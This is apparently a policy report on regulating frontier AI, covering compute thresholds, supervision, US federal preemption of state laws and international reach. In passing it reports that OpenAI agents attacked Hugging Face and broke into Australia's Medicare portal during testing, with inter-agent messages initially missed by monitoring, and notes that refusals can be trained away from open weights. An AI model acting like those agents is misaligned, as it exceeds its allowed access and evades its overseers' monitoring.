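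Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that governments should regulate how AI is used. He compared a general-purpose model to a computer because the maker of either can't guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm. But rules on use don't help when the developer loses control of a model before anyone uses it commercially.

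In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan say they think rules for frontier risks should mainly target companies, rather than AI models or their uses. They propose a law that would apply to companies based on their total yearly spending on AI research or computation and address each company's conduct as a whole. They don't want to abolish rules on models or uses.

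The case for laws aimed at the most capable models, rather than at uses of AI, is partly about cost. A law that makes every employer assess its AI tools may discourage employers from buying them, so developers would bear part of the burden through lost sales. The UK impact assessment partly supports this concern, since it estimated that ordinary businesses using AI would bear most of the cost of its strictest option.

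Ball and Ramakrishnan make a more detailed case against computation thresholds. When California's governor vetoed SB 1047, many people expected progress to come from ever-larger training runs. OpenAI instead released o1, which improved by using more computation on each answer, and o1-mini, a smaller version that almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold but beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask what computation a developer should count if it uses one model to write training data for another, restarts a failed run, or lets a model keep learning after release. If an AI system discovers a more efficient design, a new model could be powerful with much less training computation.

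SB 53 counts the computation used for the original training run and for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and other material changes to an earlier model. It doesn't clearly settle whether to count the computation used to generate training data or to complete a run that failed. New York's legislature addressed a related problem in its 2025 bill by covering some smaller models that a developer made by distillation (training them on a frontier model's outputs), but the final law dropped that clause.

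*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute thresholds as a first filter. Developers can estimate computation before training begins, and outsiders can check it more easily than they can measure danger. A high figure should lead to closer scrutiny, not determine which safeguards a model needs. This is a good reply to the complaint that computation predicts danger imperfectly, but it doesn't help with a dangerous model trained with less computation than the threshold.

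A company-based rule would cover some risks that no model threshold captures well. For example, a developer might fail to stop an insider from sabotaging its monitoring, or lose an algorithmic secret that lets a rival build a dangerous model cheaply. These problems arise from how the company is run, and they can affect several models at once. The rule would also apply throughout training, when dangerous abilities may first appear.

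A trigger based on a company's spending could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model with an efficient method or another developer's open weights. The best trigger would probably be either high spending or a model trained with a large amount of computing power. The main duties in the American laws currently apply only to companies with both such a model and high revenue. New York's 2025 bill was closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal because it tested companies by their spending on training, but the final law uses revenue instead.

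### Continuous supervision

Even when a law covers the right companies, regulators may learn too little about them from yearly plans and reports. Peter Wills, a legal researcher, has therefore argued that governments should supervise frontier developers somewhat as they supervise large banks. Supervisors would have broad access to internal information and discretion over what to investigate. They could also delay a deployment or require changes to it.

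In the continuous form of this proposal, the same officials would follow one developer throughout the year. They would regularly read its internal risk reports and data from its monitoring systems, meet its staff, and occasionally examine one subject in depth. For example, they might try to reproduce a surprisingly reassuring test result. They would not have to be based at the developer's offices, although nuclear inspectors are based at US power plants.

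This approach suits a risk that can change between annual audits. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, when no product launch would have prompted an inspection. A supervisor that already had access to the monitoring data might have asked why separate agents were communicating. It might also have missed the messages, as OpenAI did at first.

Because there are few frontier developers, the cost of supervising them is manageable. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned a team of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Assigning a team of 20 to each of six AI developers would take 120 supervisors, nearly as many as the whole AI Office employs. That would be expensive for one state but modest for the EU or the US federal government.

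Close contact can also make supervisors too sympathetic to a company, or too interested in working for it later. Relying on a few companies for fees is another risk. Washington Mutual's fees made up 12 to 15 per cent of the revenue of its main supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was slow to lower the bank's rating. If six developers funded an AI supervisor through equal fees, each would provide about 17 per cent of its budget. A legislature could reduce these risks by fixing the fees in law, requiring supervisory staff to rotate between companies every few years, and giving a second authority its own access to information.

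Developers could still hide problems from a permanent team, but less easily than from an auditor who visits once a year. The stronger reason for caution is that supervisors need a standard for deciding when to intervene, and AI has no accepted equivalent of a bank's capital ratio or a reactor's estimated accident frequency. Early supervisors would have to rely on judgement, so they should have to give written reasons for their decisions and let developers appeal.

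### Cost, entrenchment and premature rules

The least demanding parts of these laws require developers to do what the leading ones already do. California's legislature noted that major developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not always consistently. Such a law prevents a developer from quietly abandoning its framework and applies to future competitors that might never have written one, though critics can fairly say that it adds little.

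Even a moderately expensive law could pass the break-even test. If ten developers each spent $10 million a year on compliance, the law would break even by lowering the yearly probability of a $1 trillion disaster by only 0.01 percentage points. An audit that finds a serious weakness might do that, but filing nearly identical reports with three states probably would not. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state laws as an emerging patchwork. The states share most definitions, so the extra cost comes more from separate filings, deadlines and audits than from contradictory standards.

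Howard's main worry was that licensing would concentrate power in a few large companies. Several people who wrote the 2023 proposal worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which added to the concern. Compliance costs do weigh more heavily on smaller firms. For a developer that earns $500 million, $10 million is 2 per cent of revenue, but for one that earns $20 billion it is only 0.05 per cent.

The objection is weak against the present American laws, because the revenue test protects most start-ups from this burden and none of the enacted laws requires a licence based on safety. It would be stronger if regulators had to approve each release, because a large company could withstand a long wait and a start-up might not. Letting regulators intervene only in exceptional cases would create less of a barrier than requiring approval for every model, although investors might still worry about how officials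 would use that power.

Whether rules are premature also depends on what they require. Nobody yet knows which tests reliably predict loss of control, so a law that required one particular test could make developers spend money on the wrong evidence. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that an important purpose of regulation at this stage is to help governments and the public understand the risks. Waiting for certainty would leave information about those risks mainly with the companies.

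Outdated thresholds are easier to fix if the law provides a way to update them. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new act of Parliament. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. Powers to demand documents or pause a dangerous release would probably stay useful longer than either threshold, because officials could use them however developers trained later models.

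## Should federal law replace state rules on severe AI risk or add to them?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier developers. Congress had not done so by early December 2026, and its members disagreed about whether a federal law should override the state laws or add to them.

### One new risk under three kinds of federal law

Suppose researchers discover in 2028 that AI models can hide a fault in the training data they write for other models. A model that tends to break into computers could pass that tendency to its successors, and developers' usual tests would miss it. California decides that every developer should hire an outside tester to look for the fault before releasing a model.

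If federal law sets a ceiling on rules about outside testing, California can't adopt stricter ones. It can only ask the federal regulator to change the national rule. A quick and competent regulator would protect the whole country at once, but if it is slow or makes a mistake, states can't make up for it with stricter rules of their own.

If federal law sets only minimum requirements for developers, California can add its own test by passing a law. Developers normally offer the same model throughout the country, so fixing a fault found through California's test would also protect people in Texas. But California might choose a useless test, which customers everywhere would help pay for.

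Third, federal law could stop California from acting without requiring anyone else to act. This could happen if Congress barred all state rules on testing but placed its own duties only on developers of the largest models, and the fault turned up in a smaller one. Congress would then have created a gap in law, because no authority could require the test beforehand, although the developer might run it voluntarily and a court might make the developer pay for any harm later.

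US mortgage lending offers a precedent for replacing state rules with federal ones. In 2004 a federal banking agency exempted national banks from many state laws against abusive loans, although federal protections were weaker. Congress narrowed the exemption in 2010, after the mortgage crisis. This precedent is a reason for caution but not strong evidence against replacing state rules, because lenders still covered by state law made many of the worst loans.

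### From the moratorium to the FRONTIER Act

The first major federal proposal would have blocked state AI laws for ten years without adding any federal safety duties. Republicans put this moratorium in a budget bill in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

President Trump then tried to limit state laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).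 He is right that an executive order normally can't do this alone. The administration has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, and no federal statute sets safety duties for frontier developers.

Federal pressure may still have affected what states did. Utah's HB 286 would have required large frontier developers, defined by the same computation and revenue thresholds as in California, to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died after the White House used that word to describe it to the leader of Utah's Senate in February 2026. In May Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI. Either state might have done the same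 without federal pressure, and Colorado's act was about discrimination, not severe risks.

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the topics in its framework as child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education about AI. The list does not include severe risks. On 2 June Trump signed another executive order, which set up voluntary reviews of advanced models. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, but the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

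Two days later Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year bar on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois were being "federalized", but according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that it would turn a floor into a ceiling. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the three-year bar. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier safety but "net-negative as written"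 because it overrode so much state law.

On 23 July the sponsors introduced the draft's safety provisions as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

### What the bill would add and what it would bar

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that no state frontier law provides. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. A developer that disobeyed could owe up to $10 million per violation for each day it continued. To issue an order, the secretary would have to find a present or impending risk of a disaster above the casualty or damage threshold that the state laws use. That standard is high, and the Hugging Face attack alone might not have met it.

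The largest developers would also have to hire a federally licensed verification organisation, which could inspect unredacted records at any time. It would judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, whereas the auditor in Illinois mainly checks compliance with the developer's own plan and the law. If the organisation concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to refer the matter to the secretary within 72 hours.

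The bill also improves on some of the state definitions it borrows. California's law requires a report of stolen model weights only if the theft leads to harm, but the bill would require a report of the theft itself. The bill counts specialised help with a cyber weapon as a possible source of catastrophic risk, even if a human directs the attack. Its main threshold combines spending with a much lower revenue test, so a start-up with $60 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to write a safety plan that California doesn't require.

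In exchange, section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The table shows how this bar would apply to several possible state rules.

| State rule | Could a state still impose it? |
|---|---|
| Developers must publish a plan for severe risks | No |
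| Developers must hire a yearly outside auditor | No |
| Developers must report stolen weights to a state office | No |
| Hospitals must test AI before using it | Yes |
| Chatbots must have safeguards for children | Yes |
| Developers must not punish whistleblowers | Probably |
| Developers must not release an unreasonably dangerous model | Unclear |

States could therefore keep most sectoral rules but lose many of the rules that apply to developers outside any regulated sector. The ban on dangerous releases, in the last row of the table, does not obviously belong to any of the three areas, so a state might be free to ban a model but unable to demand the information it needs to decide whether to ban it. A developer would probably argue that the federal system overrides such a ban too.

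The word "new" is also ambiguous. If it means obligations that states create after Congress acts, California's existing law would survive. The sponsors evidently wanted the clause to cover existing laws too. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of its targets, and the clause forbids states to "enforce" covered rules as well as adopt them. But the summary isn't law, and a court would have to settle the question.

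If the sponsors' reading is right, the bill would produce the third outcome. The bar on state rules would take effect as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have at least a year to publish their first federal safety plans and complete their first audits. During that year, states might be unable to enforce their own requirements, and the federal ones would not yet apply.

The other mismatch would last longer. The federal duties cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the bar on state rules covers incident reports about any AI model. A state could not require the developer of a small DNA model such as Evo 2 to report that someone had used it to design a pathogen, and the federal duty wouldn't apply either. No state frontier law covers such a model now, so people would lose only the chance of future protection. The FRONTIER Act lets the federal regulator raise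 the computation threshold but not lower it, so the regulator couldn't close the gap, which would widen as training became more efficient.

### Senate draft, White House accord and November revisions

John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading Senate talks on a different bill in September, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would impose a duty of care, requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and developers could challenge those decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published any text and still disagreed about who should test the models.

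A duty of care would do more than require a safety plan, because officials or a court could find the plan inadequate even if the developer had followed it. But by mid-September, Congress had almost no chance of passing a law before the midterm elections, according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump later that month. It asks companies to have internal and external auditors assess safety, and leaves room for future regulation, but AP stresses that it is voluntary. The accord doesn't override any state law. But if Congress barred state-mandated audits and treated the accord as a sufficient replacement, a promise that companies could withdraw would replace a legal duty.

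Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and on the 19th Trahan outlined a revised FRONTIER Act with floor preemption, which would let stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that the revisions would also expand independent verification, let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, and create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department. Correction orders could be more useful than the emergency power, because officials could respond to a near miss without first finding that a catastrophe was imminent.

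A federal floor that lets states pass stricter laws creates the legal problem of deciding which laws are stricter. Suppose federal law requires developers to report ten kinds of incident within 72 hours, and a state requires them to report only five kinds, but within 24 hours. The state's deadline is stricter, but its law covers fewer incidents. Congress could let states add the shorter deadline while keeping the longer federal list, but it would have to say so clearly. Trahan had not released the full text of her revisions by the end of November.

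*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. According to the roundup, there will be at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Democrats would need four Republican votes to end a Senate filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

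Another option is to require a federal review before release. On 10 November Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act, which would give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine whether powerful models could help with cyberattacks and weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing their models.

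Lawmakers had not agreed on preemption when AP reported on the dispute on 4 December. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new session begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### The case for one national standard

Severe AI risks cross state lines. A model trained in California could help an attacker in Florida shut down hospitals in Ohio. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that even Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's HB 286 and opposes broad preemption, thinks the federal government should handle such catastrophic risks.

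State governments also have poor incentives when a risk crosses state lines. Suppose a rule would reduce expected losses across the US by $1 billion a year and cost Californian developers $200 million. California has about 12 per cent of the population, so if the losses would fall evenly, its residents would gain about $120 million. A legislature that considered only Californians might reject the rule even though it was good for the country. A state without developers has the opposite incentive, because its residents would get some of the protection while people elsewhere paid most of the cost. Congress can weigh the costs and benefits for the whole country.

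The federal government also has information that states lack. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations don't have the security clearances needed to replace a government review, and few state officials would have them either. A state can require a developer to test for weapons risks, but its officials may not know which technical advice would remove a real obstacle for a weapons programme.

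The technology industry focuses more on conflicting requirements. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, says, for example, that some laws require a company to verify users' ages while others restrict the data it needs to do this. He also warns that states may define AI products differently. This argument is weaker for the three frontier laws because they share most of their definitions and a developer that meets New York's reporting deadline usually meets California's too.

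Complying with many states' rules could still become expensive. Suppose each additional state's filings and audits cost a developer $2 million a year. For ten developers, three states would cost $60 million a year and fifty would cost $1 billion. If the rules were meant to prevent a $1 trillion disaster, they would have to lower its yearly probability by at least 0.006 percentage points to justify the cost with three states, and by 0.1 with fifty. Fifty auditors reading the same documents would probably not achieve that. The argument for a national standard therefore becomes stronger as more states add their own audits, but it is not very strong with only three laws, one of which requires an audit.

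In November 2025, Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which assumes that companies would adopt AI faster and become more productive. CCIA chose these assumptions, and its members would benefit from preemption.

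The estimate of $561 billion over ten years works out to about $56 billion a year in federal revenue. If the federal government collects about 17 cents in tax from each extra dollar of output, the economy would have to produce about $330 billion more each year to raise that much, or roughly 1 per cent of US GDP. It is hard to believe that state AI laws reduce output by that much. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is almost no guide to the cost of safety rules for a few frontier developers. Federal revenue also does not measure the overall benefit to society, because victims would bear most of the harm that a state law might have prevented.

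### The case for state law

State laws already exist, and California's has applied since January 2026, while Congress has produced only bills, drafts and outlines. At the 1 December panel discussion that Keith reports, Butler did not expect a comprehensive federal law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident of one. Enacting a federal ceiling on state rules before federal duties are ready would remove some protection immediately, and the federal protection might come late.

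States can also change their laws sooner. Illinois added compulsory audits less than a year after California passed its law. Fiefia objected to a three-year bar on state action because "Three years is a lifetime in AI", and the bar in the FRONTIER Act as introduced has no end date. But these changes don't always make the rules stricter. Colorado weakened its law within two years of passing it, and New York weakened its frontier bill before the final version took effect.

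The strongest evidence that state law is valuable is that Congress has copied from it. The FRONTIER Act's computation threshold, its casualty and damage figures and most of its definition of catastrophic risk match California's. Its compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois. Utah's failed bill also borrowed from California and added a child-protection plan for popular chatbots. If Congress had barred state AI laws in 2025, it would have had much less to work from. A permanent federal ceiling would stop states from developing more useful ideas in the areas it covered.

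Lawmakers who copy an existing law also copy its weaknesses. The FRONTIER Act, for example, keeps California's single-incident rule. Extra state laws add less protection if they all rely on the same safety plan.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, uses the term "reverse federalism" for a process in which states create a national standard in practice before Congress acts. States pass closely aligned laws, and developers adopt one set of procedures that satisfies all of them. Congress can later turn that standard into federal law. This approach would give companies much of the consistency they want and leave each state free to respond to a new risk.

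It also gives companies considerable influence over the standard. OpenAI and Anthropic helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois, according to journalist Rebecca Kern, whose account was reported by Broadband Breakfast. She expects less industry resistance to a federal law based on those state laws because the companies helped write them. Developers know which requirements are practical, but they have little reason to propose one that would stop them from releasing a profitable model. Legislators in the next state could adopt the resulting standard without knowing which stricter options the companies had opposed.

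### Terms for a federal law

A federal law should at least add the powers that states have failed to provide, particularly the power to stop a dangerous model. By setting minimum requirements without overriding state law, Congress could create an emergency power, a national office for incident reports, and expert reviews while California kept its own rules. The main drawback would be some duplicated paperwork, which federal officials could reduce by designing one report that every state agreed to accept.

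Congress may have to accept some preemption to get enough votes. It could then avoid the third outcome by barring a state rule only when a federal duty on the same subject is already in force for the same developer. A state could still regulate a small but dangerous biological model that the federal law didn't cover. Congress could also let a state act on a newly discovered risk if the federal regulator had not dealt with it within, say, six months.

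Another compromise would follow the Clean Air Act, which generally bars states from setting emission standards for new cars but lets California ask for permission to set stricter ones. Other states may then adopt California's standards, so carmakers have to meet at most two sets of standards instead of fifty. But the arrangement depends on continued federal support, and in June 2025 Trump signed resolutions that cancelled several of California's permissions. A similar clause for AI would need firmer protection if states were to rely on it.

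## How far can one country's rules reach models built abroad?

Suppose someone in Germany uses a Chinese model to help make a pathogen, and the resulting epidemic spreads to Kenya. Kenya has no power over the developer, the model or the user. Most countries are in this position, because only the US and China have frontier developers. Schwab and colleagues describe the other countries' task as governing models from companies they can neither license nor tax.

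These countries can still block some harms at home. A Kenyan bank's supervisor can forbid the bank to let a foreign model approve its payments. That works because the harm has to pass through an organisation the country controls. An epidemic that starts abroad, a cyberattack from foreign servers or a loss of control inside a foreign laboratory does not have to pass through one. For example, the OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was part of an experiment that had no Australian customer.

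### What each lever can stop

A government can set conditions on access to its market, but developers will meet expensive conditions only for a large market. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, $400 million of it in one country. It would probably accept a condition that cost $100 million a year, but it would do better to leave if the condition cost $500 million. Its departure would protect local hospitals from the model's faults, but not from an attacker who used the model elsewhere. Even the EU's conditions don't yet cover every model on sale, because developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

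Fines have a similar limit. A fine as large as the EU's maximum would be $600 million for this developer, more than it earns in the country in a year. A company with no local office or assets may not pay. In 2024 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Clearview AI, a US facial-recognition company, €30.5 million. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and called the decision unenforceable.

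Liability can sometimes reach a developer abroad when a fine can't. Courts in most US states can enforce a foreign judgment that awards compensation, but they generally won't collect a foreign government's fine. A victim abroad might therefore recover money from an American developer that the victim's own government couldn't fine effectively. But the victim could recover it only after being harmed and tracing the harm to the model.

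Governments can also refuse to buy a model unless the supplier provides evidence that it is safe. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI is not legally enforceable, but a Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies treat such ministry guidance as mandatory. Because the pressure comes through bidding for contracts, attackers and developers that don't want government contracts can ignore it.

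A country can require local deployers, such as hospitals, to test a foreign model or keep a substitute ready, which helps if many systems fail at once. It can also require cloud providers to report who is renting large numbers of chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those customers' large training runs. A country could learn a lot this way only if it has many data centres, and an attacker can still rent servers elsewhere.

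Domestic defences, such as DNA screening and vaccine preparation, work against foreign models as well as local ones. They can reduce deaths when a disease arrives from abroad, but they don't stop an epidemic from starting there.

### Why published weights defeat most of these levers

In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores. People in Italy could still download the weights of DeepSeek's models and run them on computers other than DeepSeek's. This mattered little for privacy, which was the authority's concern, because a downloaded model doesn't have to send anything to China. But the order would have done almost nothing to stop someone from using the models to develop biological weapons, since the weights were still available.

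Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can run the model without buying it or opening an account, so a government can't cut off access by banning sales or having accounts closed. The developer can't watch for suspicious requests, and users can train the model to stop refusing them. Cloud providers would struggle to notice this use. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about 500 gigabytes and fits on one server with eight high-end chips, so its user looks like an ordinary business customer. A fine might deter the developer from publishing its next model, but people could keep using the copies they already have.

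Anderljung and colleagues argued for regulating developers before release, partly because models spread so quickly. That is sound advice for a country that has frontier developers, but any other country has the least power over a model before its release.

Rules that cover only closed models, which developers keep on their own servers, therefore delay risks until open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier estimate of its was three months. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The true gap may be larger, as *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two. If the same correction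 applied to Epoch's figure, the gap would be nearly eight months.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards against its use for biological weapons. Eight months later the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.5, which scores 148 on Epoch's index of general ability, against 143 for Claude Opus 4. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train it, which is below the EU's threshold. Kimi K2.5 may be less useful to a terrorist than its score suggests, because the index does not measure knowledge of viruses. But a government that relied on Anthropic's safeguards would have had to check whether that was true within eight months.

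Four to eight months is enough time to fix many software flaws if the developer of a closed model tells defenders about them first, but it is little time to prepare biological defences. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines almost eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was exceptionally fast.

### Do EU rules spread through the market?

The EU's rules might protect people elsewhere if developers applied them to every copy of their models. The law scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect", which *Brussels effect or experimentalism* discusses in relation to the AI Act. Companies meet the EU's standards to sell there, then sell the same product everywhere because a second version would cost more than it saved. The effect is weak when a second version is cheap to make.

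In an April 2026 article that Schwab and colleagues summarise, Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argues that for most AI, it costs developers little to treat European customers differently from others. He contrasts the AI Act with the EU's data-protection law, which made companies rebuild how they stored and processed data, and running a weaker system in parallel made no economic sense. Under the AI Act, a developer can supply the same model to everyone but give full risk assessments to European customers and the minimum to others. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the EU may eventually require changes to the model itself.

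M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program, a research group, was more optimistic in October 2025, concluding that the EU's Code of Practice becomes a worldwide minimum for the developers that sign it. Iradukunda argues that the Code's safety measures apply to the model, not to the products built on it, and that customising a model for each market would cost too much. Schwab and colleagues also summarise this argument. Because of Christoph's exception, Iradukunda and Christoph disagree less about frontier models than about AI in general.

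Developers' behaviour doesn't fully fit either account. When Italy's data-protection authority acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy for about four weeks. The changes that Italy clearly caused applied only in Europe. OpenAI added an age check for Italians and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. In the week the service returned, OpenAI also gave users everywhere a setting that kept their conversations out of training, but said it had planned this anyway.

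Meta took a third course when it released Llama 3.2 in 2024. The licence barred people and companies based in the EU from using the versions that could read images, and Meta did the same with Llama 4 in 2025. It blamed uncertainty about European rules, mainly on data protection, and released the models unchanged elsewhere. Meta also declined to sign the Code of Practice, as did the leading Chinese developers, so even on Iradukunda's account the Code would not set a minimum for these companies.

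Iradukunda's claim about cost is right for training a model from scratch, but less convincing for changing what a finished model refuses to do. In February 2025 the US company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. It did this within a month of R1's release, without DeepSeek's help. A developer could presumably loosen its own model's refusals for one market at least as easily.

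The safeguards on Claude Opus 4 are better evidence for Iradukunda's argument, because Anthropic didn't limit them to Europe. But Anthropic introduced them three months before the EU's duties on such models began, so they are weak evidence that European law was the cause.

Whether a rule spreads abroad probably depends on what it requires. A developer can't protect its model weights from thieves only in Europe, so a European rule on security would help everyone. The developer also needs to test a model for dangerous capabilities only once, though people elsewhere benefit only if it fixes the problems in every market. It can vary the model's refusals and its own paperwork by country much more easily.

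Paperwork can still be useful abroad if regulators there can read it. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) proposes a standard summary of each evaluation that would state the model version, the evaluators' access to it, their methods and the hazards covered. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether the evidence met its own standard without paying for another test. These summaries would spread information more reliably than they would spread safeguards, but many countries now lack both.

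### Should other countries concentrate on deployment?

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that countries without frontier developers should largely stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies build models. He agrees with Iradukunda that separate products for each market are impractical, and he even considers the safety chapter of the Code of Practice effective. But if a European rule became really burdensome, he expects the developer to enlist the US government, and the EU to give way for fear of retaliation. Data-protection law succeeded partly because few politicians were paying attention when officials wrote it, and politicians now pay attention to AI.

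He wants these countries to govern how people use AI and to pay for their own defences. He argues that criminals may target them early because their populations are rich and their governments are less prepared. A government that knows it can't control the models also has a stronger reason to invest in defence, and some of that investment would benefit other countries. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) add that such countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their own governments and economies. In an interview with Tom Reed, Leicht also suggested that a group of allied democracies build their own frontier models, for about $500 billion over four years. Any member that hosted the developer could then regulate it directly.

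Schwab and colleagues reply that most of these countries have already made the change Leicht recommends, since the great majority of their AI provisions concern deployment. But these countries lack a connection between testing and enforcement. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions in the study have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. A legislature could let a regulator suspend local use of a model that failed a test, without waiting for a treaty. Countries that can't impose a penalty could send their incident records to the AI Office, which can. Iradukunda warns that in such partnerships the richer partner tends to choose the agenda and the methods.

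The AI Office's formal requests to developers in August 2026 are some evidence against Leicht's pessimism, because they came after he wrote. They are not a strong test, because answering questions is a small burden for a developer, and his prediction is about what happens when the EU orders a company to change or withdraw a profitable model.

Leicht's priorities and those of Schwab and colleagues are easier to combine than they seem. To defend itself, a government needs people who can test models and find out what attackers will soon be able to do. These testers need the developer's permission to examine a closed model thoroughly, but anyone can test an open-weight model, which is the kind that legal powers control least.

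### When safety depends on the least careful country

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a low-lying island where each landowner builds a stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so an owner who builds higher than the neighbours gains nothing. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, and AI risk sometimes resembles it.

Suppose countries A and B each have an independent 1 per cent chance per year that one of their models causes a worldwide disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 per cent. If A then passes strict rules that remove nine-tenths of its own risk, the new combined chance depends on whether that risk disappears or moves to B.

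| Situation | Risk from A | Risk from B | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country has strict rules | 1% | 1% | 1.99% |
| A has strict rules, and no risk moves | 0.1% | 1% | 1.10% |
| A has strict rules, and half the avoided risk moves to B | 0.1% | 1.45% | 1.55% |
| A has strict rules, and all the avoided risk moves to B | 0.1% | 1.9% | 2.00% |
| Both have strict rules | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.20% |

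If no risk moves from A to B, A's rules cut A's own risk by 90 per cent but the total by about 45 per cent. Even a complete ban in A would leave the 1 per cent from B. Loss of control is probably closest to this case, because preventing an accident in A's laboratories doesn't make one in B more likely, unless developers move to B or B's developers take more risks to get ahead.

Misuse is closer to Hirshleifer's island. If A's models refuse to help a terrorist, they can try B's, so A's rules achieve little if B's models are equally useful. If B's best model is a few months behind, A's rules delay the terrorist by about that long. Some people will give up or make a mistake during the delay, so not all of the risk shifts to B's models.

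The same figures weaken the argument that a country should wait for others to act. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, A's rules are worth about $8.9 billion a year to the world when no risk moves abroad, $4.4 billion when half of it does, and nothing on their own when all of it does. But if B then adopts the same rules, the yearly risk falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, a gain of about $18 billion a year that neither country could achieve alone.

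## Are comparable rules being adopted in other countries?

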